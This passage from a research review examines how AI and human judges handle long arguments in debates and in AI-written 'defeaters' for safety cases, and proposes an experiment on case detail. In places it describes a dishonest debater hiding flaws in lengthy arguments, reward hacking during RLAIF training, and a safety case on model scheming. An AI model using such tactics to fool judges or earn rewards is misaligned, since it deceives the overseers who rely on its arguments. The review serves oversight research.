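*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) measured length more directly. An AI agent made decisions after hearing from a group of other agents, one of which argued for a wrong answer. On most tasks, the deciding agent's accuracy fell steadily as the wrong argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Three paragraphs can hold more arguments than one sentence, so the effect may come from content as well as length. The result is still a bad sign for debates in which a dishonest model can write as much as it likes.

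The padding experiment in *Judging the Judges* helps separate the two. The three judges that favored padded answers also chose the longer answer in 88% to 100% of cases where it was more complete. So they could recognize useful content, but they also gave credit for filler.

Longer arguments can be harder to assess even when nobody is trying to mislead the judge. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank the arguments in online debates and compared their rankings with those of a formal method based on how arguments support and attack each other. With a plain prompt, the models agreed with the formal method most on the shortest quarter of arguments and less on longer ones, with a slight recovery for the longest quarter. The formal method's rankings aren't necessarily correct.

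#### Longer explanations and people

The evidence on human judges is thin. In the study *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, 24 people judged AI-written answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. Seven answers contained planted errors. The estimated chance of catching an error was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. The chance of wrongly rejecting a correct answer was 28% for short answers, 19% for medium ones and 20% for long ones, so longer answers didn't make people more suspicious of sound work.

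The 95% confidence intervals for catching an error all overlap, at 13–42% for short answers, 36–71% for medium and 17–49% for long. With seven flawed answers in three groups, at least one group had no more than two, so the pattern could easily come from which questions happened to have medium-length answers. The longest answer was 150 words, far shorter than a serious technical argument. The researchers also put each error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so participants could catch it by noticing a contradiction at the end, which they couldn't do with an obfuscated argument.

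### Debate experiments

A search for debate experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that break down the judge's accuracy by argument length or number of objections. The experiments do show that the results depend on the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. On code, logic and mathematics, debate helped more than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar limit in its title.

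Training results are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained models on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. When they trained a single model this way, the judge's rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell, because the model was learning to earn rewards at the expense of being right. Training two models to debate each other reduced this problem.

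Experimenters often control length instead of studying it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* gives debaters a word limit and three rounds of argument. These limits make sense for comparing debate with other methods, but they also prevent a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw among hundreds of steps. To test whether this tactic works, an experimenter could raise the word limit in stages, keep the opponent's checking time fixed, and record how often the dishonest side wins.

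## AI review of safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. (The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security or reliability.) Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have long used safety cases to persuade regulators. Safety cases can be much longer than experimental debates, which can be limited to a few short speeches. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

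AI developers have become interested in safety cases. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

### A claim and its defeater

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through part of a case about cyberattacks. This table shortens their example:

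| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI system offline within seven days. |
| Subclaims | Monitoring detects the attack within one day. The developer updates the safety case within five days. The system goes offline within one more day. |
| Evidence for the last subclaim | A test of the shutdown procedure succeeded. |
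| Side-claim | The test shows what would happen in a real emergency. |
| Defeater | Managers have failed to follow the procedure when under pressure to keep the system online. |

The defeater is an objection to the side-claim that links the test to the subclaim, not to the claim that the test succeeded. A critic could also attack the first subclaim, because some cyberattacks of new types have gone undetected for many weeks.

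Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that requires a team to investigate every defeater. The team refutes the defeater if it is wrong. Otherwise, the team changes the system or the argument, or accepts what remains as a residual doubt after assessing the risk. Until the team has done this, the challenged claim and every claim above it, including the top one, count as unsupported.

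One unresolved defeater can therefore keep a whole case from being accepted, just as one objection makes a pessimistic verifier reject a proof. Each added element also gives a critic something else to challenge, so false defeaters should accumulate in longer cases as false objections do in longer proofs. But the engineers can refute a false defeater and restore the claim, so it mainly wastes their time.

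### How detail lowers calculated confidence

Assurance 2.0 also offers ways to calculate confidence in the top claim. The example above has seven components that need a probability: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that the three subclaims together establish the main one. Barrett and colleagues gave these components illustrative values between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the values produced a confidence of 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubt in each component and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts came to 150%, so the confidence was zero.

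To reach 95% by either method, all seven components would need about 99.3%.

Barrett and colleagues point out that a more thorough case can therefore look weaker. The same happens to a longer proof when a verifier multiplies the scores of its steps. Suppose a team is 90% confident in a claim and splits it into three independent, necessary subclaims. The team must be about 96.5% confident in each subclaim to remain 90% confident in the original claim. That may be reasonable if the smaller claims are easier to justify. Assurance 2.0 suggests adjusting the result upwards for cases that take smaller, better-justified steps, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgment.

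Extra detail can raise the calculated confidence if it adds a second argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments are each sufficient and each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. A critic would have more to attack, but refuting one argument would not refute the other.

### Defeaters written by AI

Engineers tend to look for evidence that confirms their own argument. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) cite this bias as a reason to worry about cases that present only a positive argument. Language models can supply challenges quickly, and the main question is how many are worth investigating.

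Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, studied 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases. One case was for adaptive cruise control in cars, and the other was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, later reanalyzed the data and reported figures for each case:

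| | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the full case | 317 | 506 |
| AI-generated defeaters | 75 | 97 |
| Defeaters per 100 elements | 24 | 19 |
| Ratings that called the stated reason specific and reasonable | 70% | 69% |

(The counts add up to one more than the original total. The last two rows follow from the published figures, and the ratings come from two reviewers.)

The CERN case has 60% more elements than the cruise control case and received 29% more defeaters, but these counts can't show how a critic responds to a larger case. The researchers prompted GPT-4 with nine fragments rather than either whole case, so the number of defeaters depended on how many fragments they chose and what they asked for. If four fragments came from the cruise control case and five from CERN's, GPT-4 wrote about 19 defeaters per fragment in both cases.

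The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or real errors. A later talk, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), reported that about 5%, or about nine, contained hallucinations too severe to repair, such as completely irrelevant text. That leaves roughly 120 defeaters that the developers did not confirm but that had no such hallucinations.

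Many of those 120 were probably too vague to act on, since only about 52% of all the defeaters stated concretely what was wrong, where it was and why it mattered. Others may have raised doubts already addressed in the case. The developers were also judging criticism of their own work, so they may have rejected some valid points. The false share could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 75%.

Viger also described a study in which eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. Of the defeaters identified during the study, about 30% came only from the model and 23% only from people. So the model found defeaters that people had missed, but it missed too many of theirs to be a good substitute for human reviewers.

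Viger considers hallucinated defeaters a tolerable risk because they create false doubt rather than false confidence, which makes engineers too cautious but endangers no one. This is reasonable if engineers have time to check every defeater, but if they don't, a hundred weak ones can delay work on the one that matters. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) asks how much work searching for defeaters adds to the safety analysis that engineers already do.

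GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would probably write fewer vague defeaters. It might also write more of them.

### AI reviews of whole cases

Yu and colleagues gave models entire cases, though small ones. The five cases had between 24 and 76 elements each, and one served as a worked example in some prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the other four from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (full of errors) on four criteria.

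The average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models agreed with each other only about as often as they would by chance. A developer could therefore get quite a different review by switching models. More detailed instructions made three of the four models harsher on average, much as longer instructions made code reviewers reject more correct programs. Yu and colleagues averaged their results over the cases, so the ratings don't show whether larger cases got worse reviews.

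The models made both real and false objections. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that a safety case for a pain-relief pump offered no support for its claim that the risk of overdose had been dealt with. All four models sometimes hallucinated, for example by referring to elements that weren't in the case.

The gap in the pump case was visible because the case's structure showed a claim with no support. A risk that the author never mentioned would probably be harder to notice, as omissions are in research papers, and that risk may be the one that causes an accident.

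### Grading defeaters and recording what happened to them

If AI can write defeaters faster than people can check them, an obvious remedy is to have software grade them. Rohlinger and colleagues tried this in a paper posted in July 2026. Their data included the marks that the two reviewers gave each part of a defeater, which were 0 for missing or unusable, 1 for generic, and 2 for specific and reasonable.

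The reviewers often disagreed. When marking the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, they gave the same mark in 42 of 75 cases, about what chance would produce. Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers mostly on defeaters that the reviewers had agreed about, then tested them on disputed ones. The average F1 was 0.84, but this score seems to count a prediction as correct if it matched either reviewer. The same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately.

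The classifier also gave the top mark to the reasons in 86 of the 92 disputed defeaters, so using it as a filter would remove few of them. Even a perfect version would measure only how specific a defeater is, and a specific defeater can still be false. It would be more useful here to check whether the alleged fault exists, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does for proofs.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. A card covers the challenged claim, the defeater's source and severity, the reasons for raising or dismissing it, any remedy, and the remaining risk. In one example, a drone's sensors disagree in glare or partial cloud, so the drone alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card records that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, that the remedy isn't available on every aircraft, and that the defeater is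 still open.

Gohar and colleagues complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". The card makes such objections easier to spot, because anyone writing one would struggle to fill in the trigger and affected component fields. The severity field would separate nitpicks from serious faults. Recording why an objection was dismissed could also save engineers from investigating the same false objection after the next update, which is useful if AI critics tend to repeat their mistakes.

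However, at 20 minutes per card, writing cards for the 171 defeaters in the study by Viger and colleagues would take 57 hours. Gohar and colleagues base their proposal on a review of 46 papers and two worked case studies, and leave user studies to future work. They keep the information on separate cards partly because adding so much detail to the safety case itself makes it hard to read.

### Deciding which defeaters to resolve first

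A team with 100 open defeaters also needs to decide where to start. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument, then those that would force the widest changes if they turned out to be right. Otherwise, the team may spend weeks testing evidence for a part of the argument that it later throws away. They rank the remaining defeaters by

priority = (probability that the defeater is right + impact) ÷ effort.

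Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and a team can weight them differently. In the example, the defeater about slow detection has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, which gives it a priority of 1.38. The defeater about managers ignoring the shutdown procedure has a priority of 0.85.

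This formula ranks nitpicks too high. Suppose a critic points out a mislabelled diagram, and the objection has a 0.9 chance of being right, an impact of 0.001 and an effort of 0.1. Its priority is 9.01, far above either serious defeater. Multiplying probability by impact instead of adding them would fix this, giving slow detection a priority of 0.1 and the diagram 0.009. Barrett and colleagues do warn that impact values tend to be much smaller than probabilities, and they advise teams to test how the weights affect the ranking.

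Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o mini estimate, over several rounds, the probability that each of eight defeaters was right. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, about models scheming to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. High estimates may be fair for an unfinished safety case, but the seven are too close together to help much in ranking those defeaters. Agreement among copies of one model is also weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

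### Short cases, long cases and human reviewers

Longer safety cases don't always draw more criticism from human reviewers. Yu and colleagues describe how reviewers of a very large case may have to search hundreds of pages to find the argument, which can lead them to check the presentation and neglect the reasoning. A weak inference may then go unnoticed. This account comes from experience in safety engineering, not from an experiment, so it doesn't show how long a case has to be before reviewers start missing faults.

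A safety case can also draw objections because it leaves too much out. A separate team that included Steve Barrett reviewed Google DeepMind's case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months of work.

DeepMind had argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm in secret: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked them. Many of the reviewers' complaints concerned missing information:

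- The case didn't define "severe harm".
- It didn't say whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It didn't say whether "the AI model" included tools, memory and other software around it.

To fill the last gap, the reviewers wrote their own description of the system. It listed 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself. If DeepMind had supplied this description, the reviewers would have reported one fewer omission but could have asked about ten more components. The longer list of doubts might have been more useful, because each doubt would have identified something specific for DeepMind to test.

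The reviewers also gave two counterexamples to a claim that the case did make, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. But the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties, so the Knight Capital loss falls short of their own threshold and shows that human critics can raise doubtful objections too.

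The reviewers' approach probably made their list of objections longer. They set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias towards its own conclusion. They also applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or published it only as research. An objection such as "this doesn't specify which teams will use the model" could be serious for a deployment decision but a nitpick for a research paper.

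AI critics could make reviews like this one cheaper, but so far their established role is modest. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the team writing the case use automated defeater searches as an aid, before specialists elsewhere in the company and then outside experts examine it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes such tools as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgment. A brief search found no published example of a frontier developer letting an AI critic decide whether a safety case was good enough.

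### An experiment on detail

The same search found no study that varies how detailed a safety case is while keeping its quality fixed. Researchers could run one on a simulated system, such as a medical pump controller simple enough for software to check every state it can reach. They would then know whether the system was safe, and could write four versions of the case for it:

| Version | Elements | What it would test |
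|---|---|---|
| Brief | 20 | The baseline |
| Wordy | 20, with as many words as the detailed version | The effect of length without more claims |
| Detailed | 200, with each subclaim split into smaller supported ones | The effect of spelling out the argument |
| Overbuilt | 200, including many true claims that the conclusion doesn't need | The effect of unnecessary material |

All four versions would describe the same system, cover the same hazards and use the same evidence. The hardest part would be making the brief version as good as the detailed one, since spelling out an argument can improve it. Safety engineers would need to agree beforehand on how much detail a sound case requires, and confirm that the brief version meets that standard. Otherwise, a critic's objections to missing detail would be valid.

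The researchers would also plant the same three errors in copies of each version: a false test result, an inference that doesn't follow and a missing hazard. The clean copies would reveal false defeaters, and the faulty copies would show whether extra detail hides real problems.

Engineers who don't know the purpose of the experiment would sort each defeater into one of four groups: serious, true but minor, already answered elsewhere in the case, or false. The "already answered" group matters because a longer case has more places where the answer could be. Reviewers in the earlier study agreed poorly, so the engineers should practice on a separate set of defeaters and resolve their disagreements before starting.

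If the critic wrongly objects to 2% of sound elements, it will raise an average of 0.4 false defeaters to a brief case and 4 to a detailed one. Over ten systems, the totals would be 4 and 40, and 4 is too few to show whether the rate per element has changed. Running the critic again on the same cases wouldn't help much if it repeats its mistakes. The researchers could instead cut the ten detailed cases into 100 fragments of 20 elements and have the critic review each one separately. The same 2,000 elements would then appear in both short and long reviews, though the researchers would have to exclude complaints about missing material that is in another fragment.

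Researchers should run the whole experiment twice, once with a fixed limit on how much the AI critic reads and writes for each case, and once with a limit that grows with the number of elements. They should also record how many hours engineers need to resolve all the defeaters. Under Assurance 2.0, a sound case should eventually pass whether it receives 20 false defeaters or none, so the extra work of resolving them may be the main drawback of the added detail.

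Viger and colleagues released their data and software, so a team could already run a cheaper pilot by giving a current model the entire cruise control case and then its fragments. The pilot could show how the number of reported defeaters changes, but engineers would have to check which are real, because nobody knows how many faults the case contains.
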